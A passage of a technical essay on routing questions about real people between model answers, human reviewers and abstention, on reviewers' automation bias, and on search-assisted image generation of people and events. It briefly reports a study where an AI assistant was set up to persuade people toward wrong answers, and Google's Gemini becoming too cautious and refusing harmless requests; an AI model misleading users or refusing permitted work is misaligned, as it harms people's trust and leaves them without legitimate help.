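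However, the gains can be smaller. When DeepSeek-V3 generated the answers in *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026), an AI judge rated 42.9% of them correct with the best trained routers and 39.3% with the best fixed retrieval method. On medical questions, the trained routers ranged from 1.2 points worse than the fixed method to 1.1 points better.

Commercial routers, which choose among language models to save money, have done worse. Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in 14 settings in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. None beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and one was more than 10 points less accurate. The routers responded mostly to a question's topic and very little to its difficulty. A router that relies mostly on topic when handling requests about people could send everything about politics to a search and miss an accusation in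 a limerick.

Wang and colleagues partly blame the usual goal of high accuracy at low cost. A stronger model helps most on moderately hard questions, because both models are likely to fail on the hardest ones. A router with this goal gains little by sending the hardest questions to the stronger model. Their own router did follow difficulty, but it was no more accurate than choosing between the models at random, because the two models were well chosen and routing could add little accuracy.

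Routing should help more when the routes differ as much as a model's memory, a court record and a human reviewer. Having those routes also changes how the router should handle the hardest questions. If no model is likely to be right about a fraud charge, a router that can only choose between models may as well use the cheap one, but a router that can also abstain or refer the question should do one or the other.

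## Sending requests to human reviewers

Human reviewers have limited time, so each referral can delay later requests. Reviewers also make mistakes and sometimes approve errors they should catch. A router that assumes every review adds the same delay and produces a correct answer will refer too many requests when reviewers are busy, and it will overestimate the accuracy of reviewed answers regardless of how busy they are.

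### A referral rule that counts the queue

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a system that either gives a language model's answer or sends the question to a queue for experts. A wrong answer has a cost *c*, each referral has a fee, and each waiting request adds a holding cost in every round. The marginal cost of a referral, *M*, is the fee plus the extra waiting that one more request will cause. As in Chow's rule, answering has an expected cost of *c*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the model's accuracy at its current confidence level. The system should therefore refer when *c*(1 − *h*) is greater than *M*, which means when

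*h* < 1 − *M*/*c*

A longer queue raises *M* and so lowers the accuracy at which the system will answer by itself.

Suppose an error costs 100, the fee is 4 and each waiting request costs 1 per hour. The only reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a request in any hour. Suppose also that no more requests arrive, although the full calculation includes the delay a referral causes to later requests. In this queueing model, a referral adds an average of 1 hour of waiting if the queue is empty and 19 hours if nine others are ahead of it. *M* is then 5 or 23, and the threshold is 95% or 77%. If the language model is right 90% of the time on questions like the one about the mayor's fraud charge, the system refers the question when the queue is empty and answers it when nine requests are waiting.

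This is troubling because the risk to the mayor is the same in both cases, a 10% chance of a false answer. The only difference is how many other people have asked questions. In the model, the queue also has a maximum length, and once it is full the system answers however uncertain the answer is.

Much of the problem disappears if the system can also abstain. Suppose a newspaper would lose 8 by leaving the question open.

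| Route | Cost with an empty queue | Cost with nine waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 10 | 10 |
| Refer | 5 | 23 |
| Abstain | 8 | 8 |

The system now refers the question when the queue is short and abstains when it is long. Raising the error cost to 1,000 would also help, because the threshold with nine requests waiting would be 97.7% and the system would still refer the question. Saketos and colleagues use one error cost for every question, but an operator could vary it or reserve some of the reviewers' time for claims of wrongdoing.

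The amount of human review a system needs depends on how well it chooses which work to refer to people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Learning from answers that nobody checks

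The rule depends on the model's accuracy at each confidence level, which the system learns from reviewers' verdicts. But it gets verdicts only on the requests it refers. If the first three answers that reviewers check at some confidence level happen to be right, a system that used the average would estimate the model's accuracy at that level as 100%, stop referring such answers and never receive the evidence to correct the estimate.

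The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues, KL-PBD, avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the verdicts so far. If all *n* verdicts at a confidence level are favourable and the system expects *T* requests in total, the estimate is

e^(−(ln *T* + ln ln *T*)/*n*)

With 100,000 requests, three right answers out of three give an accuracy estimate of only 1%, 20 out of 20 give 50%, and 100 out of 100 give 87%. The system would need about 270 right answers in a row to pass a threshold of 95%. It therefore refers many requests to human reviewers at first and answers more itself as evidence accumulates.

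The researchers tested this on maths problems (GSM8K and NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). A small open model, Qwen3-4B, answered each question 20 times, with self-consistency as its confidence score. The table shows the extra loss over 100,000 questions compared with an ideal policy based on the model's actual accuracy at each confidence level. Each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss.

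| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD, less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Average of past verdicts | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Confidence taken at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learns accuracy but ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

Taking the confidence score at face value worked fairly well on NuminaMath, where it even beat the standard version of KL-PBD. It failed on the medical questions, where the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. Ignoring the queue did little harm on GSM8K because the model was right about 95% of the time and its answers rarely needed human review.

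KL-PBD assumes that the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes, which stops being true when a provider replaces the model. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) proposes a method that keeps checking by requesting help on a small random share of the cases the system would otherwise handle alone. If that share is 5%, each sampled case in which help improves the output represents about 20 such cases. The method aims to limit missed support, which is how often the system acts alone when help would have improved the output. In four kinds of task, Gemini 2.5 Flash requested help much less often under this method than when it decided for itself, without missing more of the cases where help mattered.

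Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, and their tests used answer keys in place of experts. In one simulation, the model was right 68% of the time. Referring questions to experts raised accuracy to 77% with slow experts and 99% with fast ones, but only because every referred question counted as correct.

### Whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes

Experts make more mistakes when an AI system gives them a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3%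 and 45.5%.

This tendency to accept automated advice too readily is called automation bias. It matters especially for routing because a good router sends reviewers the requests that the model is likely to get wrong. An operator who measures reviewers' accuracy on ordinary requests, where most drafts are right, will overestimate their accuracy on the requests they actually receive.

How many errors people catch also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. They caught 82% of typing errors but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A reviewer may likewise notice a misspelled name in an answer about a mayor but miss the difference between a charge and a conviction. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants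 made no meaningful difference, but people sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts.

People can also reject AI advice that is correct. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy and members of the public both did this more often than they followed wrong advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An operator therefore has to measure how often its own reviewers follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

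Reviewers also need to learn how often they were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded them 48% of the time when they received no feedback, but 21% when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Such feedback is scarce for claims about people, but an operator can supply some by including drafts whose accuracy it already knows.

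### Fatigue

A long queue can make reviews worse as well as slower. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people under time pressure prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this kind of effect together with limited attention and finds that, past some point, more referrals make a system less safe. This result comes from modelling rather than from observing people. The queue rule omits this effect because *M* includes waiting time but not the extra errors a hurried reviewer makes.

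Fatigue is hard to detect from speed alone. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 on each of the rest, but they may simply have become better at the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the AI less often over time, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. A falling rate of disagreement could also mean that the model has improved, so the drafts with known errors are useful here too. The paper also suggests moving people between tasks.

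### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Adding a person to an AI system doesn't always improve the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

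When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI.

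Most of these experiments used older types of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But the loss reappears in newer work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples by hand, so they may have missed papers that the agents misread.

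Results are more encouraging for fact-checking. In *CANDY* (2025), a test on Chinese misinformation, GPT-4o alone was right 78% of the time on questions from before its training ended. People using it were right 79.3% to 85.0% of the time, depending on their education, and 81.0% to 87.7% of the time when the system also searched the web. Each educational group had only 12 people.

The average loss probably overstates what a router would lose. Such experiments usually have people work with the AI on every case, whereas a router can refer only those where the model is weak and a person is more likely to do better. But the person needs some advantage, such as access to court records. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this was only a correlation. For a mayor's biography, for example, the model could write the text while a person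 checks the sentence about a trial.

### What the reviewer should receive

The reviewer needs the user's request, the evidence, the reason for the referral and, at some point, the draft. The request shows what the output is for. The evidence should include the original passages and a list of the archives and years that the system searched, because a reviewer can't judge "no record found" without knowing where the system looked. The reason should be a question that a person can settle, such as "Is the mayor in this 1998 court report the current mayor?", rather than a label such as "low confidence".

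In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting material. They had 162 people judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles, about 30% of which were wrong. Each person could consult the full article, three relevant passages or an AI explanation of the answer. The last column gives a rough estimate, based on the other figures, of how many wrong answers people caught.

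| Material | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 41% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people with the AI explanation missed more than half of the errors. The researchers had told the model to justify the answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. Passages are a good default for checking a simple fact. For answers that summarised or listed several things, people did best with the full article. A reviewer who has to decide whether a mayor was ever cleared of a charge will often need the full article too.

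The draft can bias the review in a similar way. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure details in films. In one experiment, participants said "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI, but only 3% of the time when they could consult an AI whose answers were all wrong. In a later experiment, paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones raised the rate with AI only to 8%, compared with 41% without it. The participants were not professional reviewers, but the effect is worrying for the fraud question, where "I can't establish this" is often the correct verdict.

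One way to reduce over-reliance on AI is to have reviewers decide before they see the draft, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this works. However, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out that such methods can reduce over-reliance without making people better at telling good advice from bad, since people may just reject more advice of both kinds. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review of health-care studies, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

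As a sensible compromise, the reviewer can record a verdict from the request and the evidence, then see the draft only if it disagrees with that verdict. *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) describes a system that works this way. It shows the person its own answer and similar past decisions, then stores the person's final choice as a precedent. The paper tests the system only with simulated people. Stored precedents can also preserve a mistake, so an operator should recheck those that concern real people, especially when a court case has developed since the decision.

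Deciding first takes longer and lengthens the queue, so an operator might require it only for serious claims. The buttons on the screen matter for every request. People in the study by Beck and colleagues rejected fewer AI answers if they had to supply the right figure themselves, although they also rejected fewer correct ones. A reviewer should be able to reject an accusation, or mark it as unverifiable, without writing a replacement.

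### Treating the verdict as advice

Even a careful reviewer's answer may need correcting. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) study experts whose numerical estimates have predictable errors. Suppose the model estimates that 4,000 people attended a protest and an expert says 6,000. If the true figure has usually been a quarter of the way from this expert's estimate to the model's, the system should report 5,500. An expert with a consistent bias can therefore be worth paying even if their uncorrected answers are poor.

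The system has to choose an expert while it is still learning how to correct that expert's answers, so early errors can make a useful expert seem not worth consulting. The algorithm allows for this by favouring experts whose corrected answers might still be good. On four sets of test data, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. It needs the true value after every prediction, which is realistic for the weather but not for most claims about people.

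The system can't adjust a yes-or-no verdict in this way, but it can still estimate how likely the verdict is to be right. Suppose 2% of comparable mayors have faced a fraud charge, and a reviewer finds 90% of those charges but also wrongly reports one for 1% of the other mayors, perhaps by confusing people with the same name. Among 10,000 mayors, the reviewer would correctly report 180 charges and wrongly report 98, so a "yes" would be right only about 65% of the time. The system should therefore ask for the court document before repeating the accusation. A second reviewer who uses the same web pages may make the same mistake.

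### Choosing the reviewer

Expertise helps only if it fits the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did their normal kind of work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees in medicine agree with wrong AI output more often. But expertise alone is not a reliable safeguard, because even the most experienced of the radiologists did badly on familiar work when the suggestions were wrong.

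The right reviewer can depend on the reason for the referral. A fact-checker is a good choice for a disputed claim with conflicting sources. An archivist is better placed to establish which of two people with the same name appears in an old record, or when and where someone took a photograph. Questions about what a legal document means should go to a lawyer or a court reporter, since a general fact-checker may miss the difference between a dropped charge and an acquittal. A newsroom may also have its own rules about who has to approve the result.

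The person described often knows the facts best. A mayor can correct a birthday or say whether a picture from a protest shows someone else, and Brian Hood could have corrected ChatGPT's claim about the bribery case immediately. But a mayor who did face a charge has a reason to deny it. The system should treat the reply as evidence, include any denial and leave the decision to someone independent. Contacting the mayor can also reveal that somebody is asking questions, so the system should get the user's agreement first.

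### When no reviewer is available

Most consumer chatbots have no one to check an answer before the user sees it, so reviewing it falls to the user, who usually does it poorly. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey in which fewer than one in three users said they verified AI-generated content. A warning below a doubtful accusation therefore does little to protect the mayor.

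Such a chatbot should treat the queue as permanently full and choose among its other routes. For the fraud question, it can return a court record or news report if it finds one that clearly concerns this mayor. Otherwise it should say where it searched and that it couldn't establish the answer. It can then name the court that would hold the records and help the user write to that court or to a fact-checking organisation. The user can still settle some things, such as which mayor the question is about.

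Staff can also review answers after users receive them. Checking a random sample of answers about real people delays no one and provides some of the verdicts the router otherwise lacks. Staff can also handle complaints from the people described, who need a way to report errors without an account. If a complaint proves correct, the company should store the correction where the system will find it the next time someone asks about that person, because the model may otherwise repeat the false claim.

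## Pictures and video of real people and events

A language model that doesn't know a mayor's birthday can write "I don't know", but an image generator has no equivalent response. As *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* points out, developers train image generators to always output an image. The training includes no examples where the right response is to draw nothing, so a generator has no way to recognise or report a gap in its knowledge.

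If a product declines to draw something, the refusal usually comes from a component other than the image generator, such as a language model that reads the request first. That component also has to estimate what the generator can draw, and names in the prompt don't predict this well. Qwen-Image drew many prompts with proper names well, and some of the prompts it drew badly contained hardly any names. It is not yet known whether probes or uncertainty estimates, like those used for language models, could predict what a generator can draw.

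### When a search improves the picture

*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* introduces SearchGen, a set of 20,939 prompts modelled on requests that generators got wrong for real users. The prompts ask for things such as a new mascot, a celebrity, a national flag or a Spartan battle line with the right armour. The researchers extracted 31,537 people, places and things from users' requests, and 93.1% of these appeared in only one prompt, so training alone is unlikely ever to cover them all.

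The test set has 651 prompts that need outside knowledge and 100 that don't. An AI judge scores each picture from 0 to 100 on up to nine qualities, including likeness to reference photographs and physical plausibility. Its scores correlated at 0.87 with people's ratings of 500 pictures.

Qwen-Image-2 averaged 70.7 on the prompts that need no outside knowledge and 31.6 on the rest, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 71.1 and 71.0. The researchers attribute the difference to live search inside OpenAI's product, but acknowledge that they can't tell from public documentation whether the commercial systems search. They chose the 100 easier prompts because generators did well on them, which accounts for some of the drop in other systems' scores.

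The next table shows how searching affected Qwen-Image-2. In the selective condition, Google's Gemini 3 Flash decided what to search for.

| What the prompt needs | No search | Search for everything | Selective search, keeping the better picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside knowledge | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Visual references | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Facts in text | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

Searching for everything improved the pictures when the generator lacked knowledge and made them worse when it didn't. But the selective condition had a second advantage, because the system made one picture with the search results and one without, then kept the better one. Suppose a generator's pictures are equally likely to score 60 or 80. One picture averages 70, but the better of two averages 75, even if the search contributes nothing. So some of the rise from 70.7 to 76.5 probably came from choosing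 between two pictures.

The researchers define a generator's knowledge boundary by how much a search adds. Let *Q* be the quality of a picture, from 0 to 1, and let *k* be a piece of knowledge, such as the design of a flag. Then *k* lies inside the boundary if

average of [*Q* with a search for *k* − *Q* without a search] < ε

where the average is over all prompts that need *k*, and ε is a small tolerance. The system should search only for knowledge outside the boundary. The boundary differs between generators and moves when developers train a generator further.

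This definition helps decide when to search, but it doesn't measure how much information a generator has, because a search that finds nothing useful also adds less than ε. If nobody photographed yesterday's protest, its appearance would count as inside the generator's boundary even though the generator has no information about it. The router therefore needs a separate rule for whether to draw the protest at all.

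To limit the harm from searching, the system works in three steps:

- **Gate.** A language model lists what the generator may be missing and rates each gap as critical, important, moderate or minimal. Only critical and important gaps trigger a search, with at most three queries for pictures or text. A poster of the Shanghai Tower needs a search because generators often get its spiral shape wrong, but a porcelain teapot doesn't.
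- **Filter.** The model picks the search result that fills the gap with the least unrelated content.
- **Integrate.** The model rewrites the prompt to specify what the generator should copy from each picture. With a photograph of the mayor at a ribbon-cutting, it could ask for the face and the chain of office so that the ribbon doesn't end up at the protest.

The researchers also trained the two components to suit each other. A small generator, Flux.2-Klein-4B, made several pictures for each prompt and learned to prefer the best to the worst. The language model that controls the search then learned from its decisions that had led to better pictures than average. On prompts that need outside knowledge, the score rose from 26.4 to 29.2 after the generator was trained, and to 31.8 after the language model was trained too. The retrained language model scored only 26.8 with the original generator.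 An operator who replaces a generator should therefore expect to retune the rule for when to search.

### Finding a picture of something new

A search can also return the wrong picture, especially for something that appeared only days ago. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* measures this with Savanna, a set of 500 prompts based on news from July 2026. An AI pipeline picked new things in the news, such as a football kit or the face-shaped bag that Winnie Harlow carried at the World Cup. It searched for pictures of each one published no later than three days after the news, and kept the item only if at least half of the top eight results showed something else. Three annotators then checked that each prompt had exactly one right answer.

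Even systems that gave frontier models search tools often failed. The best, SCOPE with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found a correct reference image for 51.5% of the prompts. Ranger-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task, found one for 67.2%. It follows three steps:

- **Locate.** The model searches for text first, to learn what the thing is and what distinguishes it. For a redesigned soft-drink bottle, it learned from the official announcement that the new version has a black cap.
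- **Corroborate.** It compares each picture with those facts, with the title and source page, and with the other pictures. This helps it reject last season's kit or an older bottle.
- **Isolate.** It chooses the clearest picture and crops out everything else. On 102 prompts, cropping raised the score for drawing the right thing by 6.3 points with one generator and 3.8 with another.

Better references greatly improved the finished pictures. Google's Nano Banana Pro had a generation score of 26.1 out of 100 with its own built-in search and 58.9 with Ranger's references. Some of Ranger's lead may come from training on prompts made by the same pipeline as the test prompts, although from earlier news. On two tests by other researchers, Ranger still beat the best comparable system, by 28.2 to 19.8 and by 27.75 to 26.35.

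Image search also improves in the days after something new is released. The researchers repeated the same image search for 50 new things after their release. A correct picture was among the top eight results in 68% of searches within 24 hours, 76% on the third day and 80% on the seventh. A system that finds no photograph of yesterday's protest can reasonably suggest trying again later.

Savanna mostly tests objects, though, and every prompt deliberately puts the object in a new scene. One prompt is for a picture of a man in a tiled hallway wearing the shoes from Richard E. Grant's Wimbledon outfit. The judge checks whether the shoes are right and whether the picture follows the prompt, but not whether the scene took place, because it is meant to be invented.

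### Results for people and events

*Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports separate results for people and events. The paper's system, ORIG, searches for text and pictures, discards irrelevant or inconsistent material, and repeats until a language model finds the evidence sufficient. It then writes a detailed prompt and passes it to the image generator with the chosen pictures. The paper's test, FIG-Eval, has 514 prompts, including 52 about people and 49 about events. GPT-5 scores each picture by answering true-or-false questions about visible details, such as colours, positions and the order of events.

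The following results are for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, now an old generator.

| What the generator received | People | Events |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| A prompt that GPT-5 expanded from memory | 30.0% | 39.5% |
| Evidence found by ORIG | 41.0% | 47.6% |
| References chosen by human annotators | 76.7% | 82.1% |

The starting scores are low partly because the researchers removed prompts that models could already draw correctly without a search. Comparing the last two rows suggests that finding the right evidence was the largest remaining problem. Even with human-chosen references, though, the generator got nearly a quarter of the details about people wrong. The scores could also be slightly too high, because the correct answer to every question is "true" and a judge that tends to agree would give too many points.

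For events, text was more useful than pictures. ORIG reached 45.4% when it retrieved only text and 40.6% when it retrieved only pictures, probably because a photograph rarely shows the order in which things happened. For people, the two were almost equal, at 34.1% and 33.9%, and ORIG reached 41.0% when it used both.

### An accurate face in a scene that never happened

A picture of a person at an event can be inaccurate about at least two things, the person's appearance and what happened. Reference images help mainly with appearance. One SearchGen prompt asks for the Chinese celebrity Yang Chaoyue, who was born in 1998, working in a field in the 1970s. The system retrieved a photograph of her face along with pictures of period clothing and a rural scene. The prompt's scoring guide gives 40% of the weight to her likeness, 40% to the clothing and farm, and 20% to the atmosphere, so a picture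 could get full marks even though the scene can't have happened.

That request is harmless because the date gives it away. Nothing similar would warn someone who sees a realistic picture of a mayor at yesterday's protest, and a better likeness makes the picture more convincing. Let *q* be the probability that the mayor attended, *b* the chance that a viewer takes the picture as evidence, and *L* the harm of a false belief. The expected harm is then

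(1 − *q*) × *b* × *L*

Suppose *q* is 0.5 and *L* is 100. If a picture with a generic face convinces 10% of viewers, the expected harm is 5. If a retrieved photograph improves the likeness and the picture convinces 60%, the expected harm rises to 30, even though the picture would score higher on a test of likeness.

The system should therefore find out whether the mayor attended before it looks for a photograph of the mayor. It can use the same text searches and evidence checks as for a written answer, then either return a press photograph with its date, photographer and caption or tell the user that the mayor was somewhere else.

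The choice is harder if nobody has confirmed or denied that the mayor was there. The following illustration gives each route a penalty for not providing exactly what the user asked for, plus the expected harm at *q* = 0.5. The archive photograph is an older one, shown with its date.

| Route | Cost to the user | Chance that a viewer is misled | Total if *L* = 2 | Total if *L* = 20 | Total if *L* = 100 | Total if *L* = 1,000 |
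|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive photograph | 2 | 2% | 2.02 | 2.2 | 3 | 12 |
| Labelled illustration | 1 | 5% | 1.05 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 26 |
| Realistic generated scene | 0 | 60% | 0.6 | 6 | 30 | 300 |
| Refusal | 5 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A realistic generated scene is the best choice only when a false belief would do almost no harm, as with a picture of the mayor planting a tree. A labelled illustration is best when that harm is rated 20, and an archive photograph when it is rated 100. If the user wants to see the mayor throwing a firework at the police, the system should refuse. The numbers are guesses, and the result changes if labels work less well than assumed in the table.

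An archive photograph can mislead too. If an editor puts a five-year-old picture of the mayor beside a report on the protest, readers may think it shows the protest. The system should put the date on the picture itself, or at least in a caption that downloads with it.

An illustration should look like a drawing and leave out unconfirmed details, such as the words on the banners or the people standing beside the mayor. A drawing of the mayor shaking hands with the leader of an extremist group would be damaging in any style. A map of the route or a picture of the town square might meet the user's needs without depicting anyone.

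Refusing protects the mayor, but a user who gets only a refusal learns nothing and may turn to a less careful generator. The system can also list where it searched and offer an older photograph.

### False memories from edited pictures

People can remember details from an altered picture even if they saw the original first. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 people 24 photographs of daily life, news and other subjects. After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, participants saw the same photographs, a set in which AI had edited half of them, or five-second AI videos made from either set, depending on their group. The edits changed details such as a bride's expression, the time of day or whether a military vehicle was present. The researchers then asked what the original photographs had shown.

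| What people saw in the second set | False memories about the 12 photographs chosen for editing |
|---|---|
| The original photographs | 18.9% |
| AI videos of the originals | 23.7% |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% |

People who saw videos of edited photographs were also about 1.19 times as confident in their false memories as the control group. When the edit had changed a person, 45.3% of the answers in that group were false memories. The extra effect of video is less certain than the effect of editing, because the researchers don't list the differences between edited photographs and their videos, or between the originals and their videos, as statistically significant.

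The second set carried the label "AI-enhanced image", and the participants knew they were looking at filtered versions. These warnings didn't prevent the false memories, but every group saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced them. "AI-enhanced" is also vague and could refer to better lighting. A label such as "Illustration: the mayor's attendance is unconfirmed" might work better because it identifies the doubtful claim.

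The experiment tested people's memories of photographs a few minutes after they saw them, so it may not predict what someone who attended a protest would remember a year later. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a label as a complete safeguard, and to be careful when editing real photographs. If a user asks a system to tidy up a picture of a protest and the system removes a banner, it has changed the record of what happened. Editors should keep the original and list the changes.

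### What image and video products allow

Image and video products already put real people in invented scenes. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used GPT Image 2 to alter famous pictures with only one-sentence instructions. They added George Orwell, who died in 1950, to the 1986 World Cup final, and the German novelist Karl May, who died in 1912, to a still from *Casablanca*. They chose not to insert living singers, actors, or heads of state or government, so the test doesn't show how the product handles those people. In the false-memory experiment, Luma's Dream Machine made videos from a set of photographs that included politicians.

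OpenAI's rules have relied heavily on consent. In March 2025 the company let ChatGPT users make pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out. Its Sora video app, launched that September, blocked videos of living public figures unless they had agreed to appear. Consent protects people's control over their likeness, but it doesn't make a scene accurate. A mayor might approve a picture that misleads voters by showing a visit to flood victims that never took place.

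A product with built-in web search may get a mayor's face right but still accept the user's description of the event. If it blocks the mayor's name, it may still accept an uploaded photograph or a description such as "the woman who runs College Park, Georgia". The router should therefore judge who the finished picture will appear to show and what they will appear to be doing.

### Historical scenes

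In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google apologised and temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

A search for reference images might not have prevented this mistake, because the system applied a general rule regardless of how much the prompt specified. Varying a person's ethnicity is reasonable for the prompt "a doctor", but it creates a false picture of history for a prompt about German soldiers in 1943, which leaves much less open. A router could handle both prompts by first listing what each one fixes, directly or through its date and place, and allowing variation only in the rest.

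Later research found errors of a more ordinary kind. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) used three open generators to make 30,000 pictures of common activities in ten periods, from prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". A language model listed objects that wouldn't belong in each scene, and three vision models voted on whether the picture contained them. The pictures included headphones in the 18th century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. With Stable Diffusion 3, the worst of the three, the check flagged 20% of the pictures of the 19th century and 25% of those of the 1930s. The check agreed with human judgements 75% of the time, so these rates are approximate.

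The pictures' style also varied with the period. Stable Diffusion XL made 93% of its 17th-century pictures look like engravings, and black and white was the most common style in all three generators for the 1910s, 1930s and 1950s. This can make an invented scene resemble an archive photograph, though the style isn't itself a factual error. If a user asks for a picture of a mayor in 1930, a modern drawing style would be less misleading than a grainy black-and-white one. The style may be hard to change by prompt alone. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion XL for photorealistic pictures without a monochrome look, it often produced paintings or illustrations instead.

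De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also compared the gender and race of the people in the pictures with GPT-4o's estimates of what was plausible for each activity and period. The generators often showed more men and more white people than estimated. This evidence is weaker because the estimates aren't historical records, and the researchers could compare them with real statistics for only a few activities.

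### Automatic checks of the finished picture

A system can also check a picture before showing it to the user. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns a prompt into a list of visible facts. A language model suggests what the picture should show, a vision model describes a reference photograph, and another step combines the two and removes anything unsupported. For "the Statue of Liberty in 1890", the list should require a copper-brown statue, because the green layer hadn't formed yet.

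The method turns each fact into a yes-or-no question, and a vision model answers from the picture alone. A "yes" scores 1, a "no" 0 and an "unknown" 0.5, and the average is the picture's score. If the picture gets the main subject or scene badly wrong, the system makes a new one. If the final score exceeds 95%, the system keeps the picture. Otherwise, it sends the picture to an editing model to correct the errors.

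To test the scores, Lim and colleagues compared real photographs with generated pictures for the same prompts. They counted a pair as correct if the real photograph scored at least as high as the generated one. FAGER was correct on 83% of history prompts, 73% of science prompts and 97% of prompts about particular cultures. The best earlier method reached 72%, 56% and 83%.

This test is easy because it counts ties as correct, so a method that gave every picture the same score would get 100%. A small comparison with human ratings is more reassuring: FAGER agreed with people on eight of ten pairs of products and nine of ten pairs about cultures. Corrections based on FAGER raised one generator's history score from 74.6 to 81.2, but those scores also came from FAGER.

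For the protest, FAGER might check whether the picture shows a crowd, whether people are holding banners and whether the main figure matches photographs of the mayor. A convincing fake would pass all three checks. The method tests whether a picture looks right for its prompt, so it can catch a wrong chain of office but not a false claim that the mayor was there.

A multimodal model, which accepts both pictures and text, could instead use its own knowledge to spot an impossible event. Bao and colleagues tested 36 such models on famous pictures, including 1,359 edited versions that contradicted a recorded fact, 148 edited versions that didn't, and 474 unaltered originals. The edits were hard to see, and two detectors that look for technical traces did little better than chance. The researchers counted an answer as well founded only if the model also identified what had changed or which fact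 the change contradicted.

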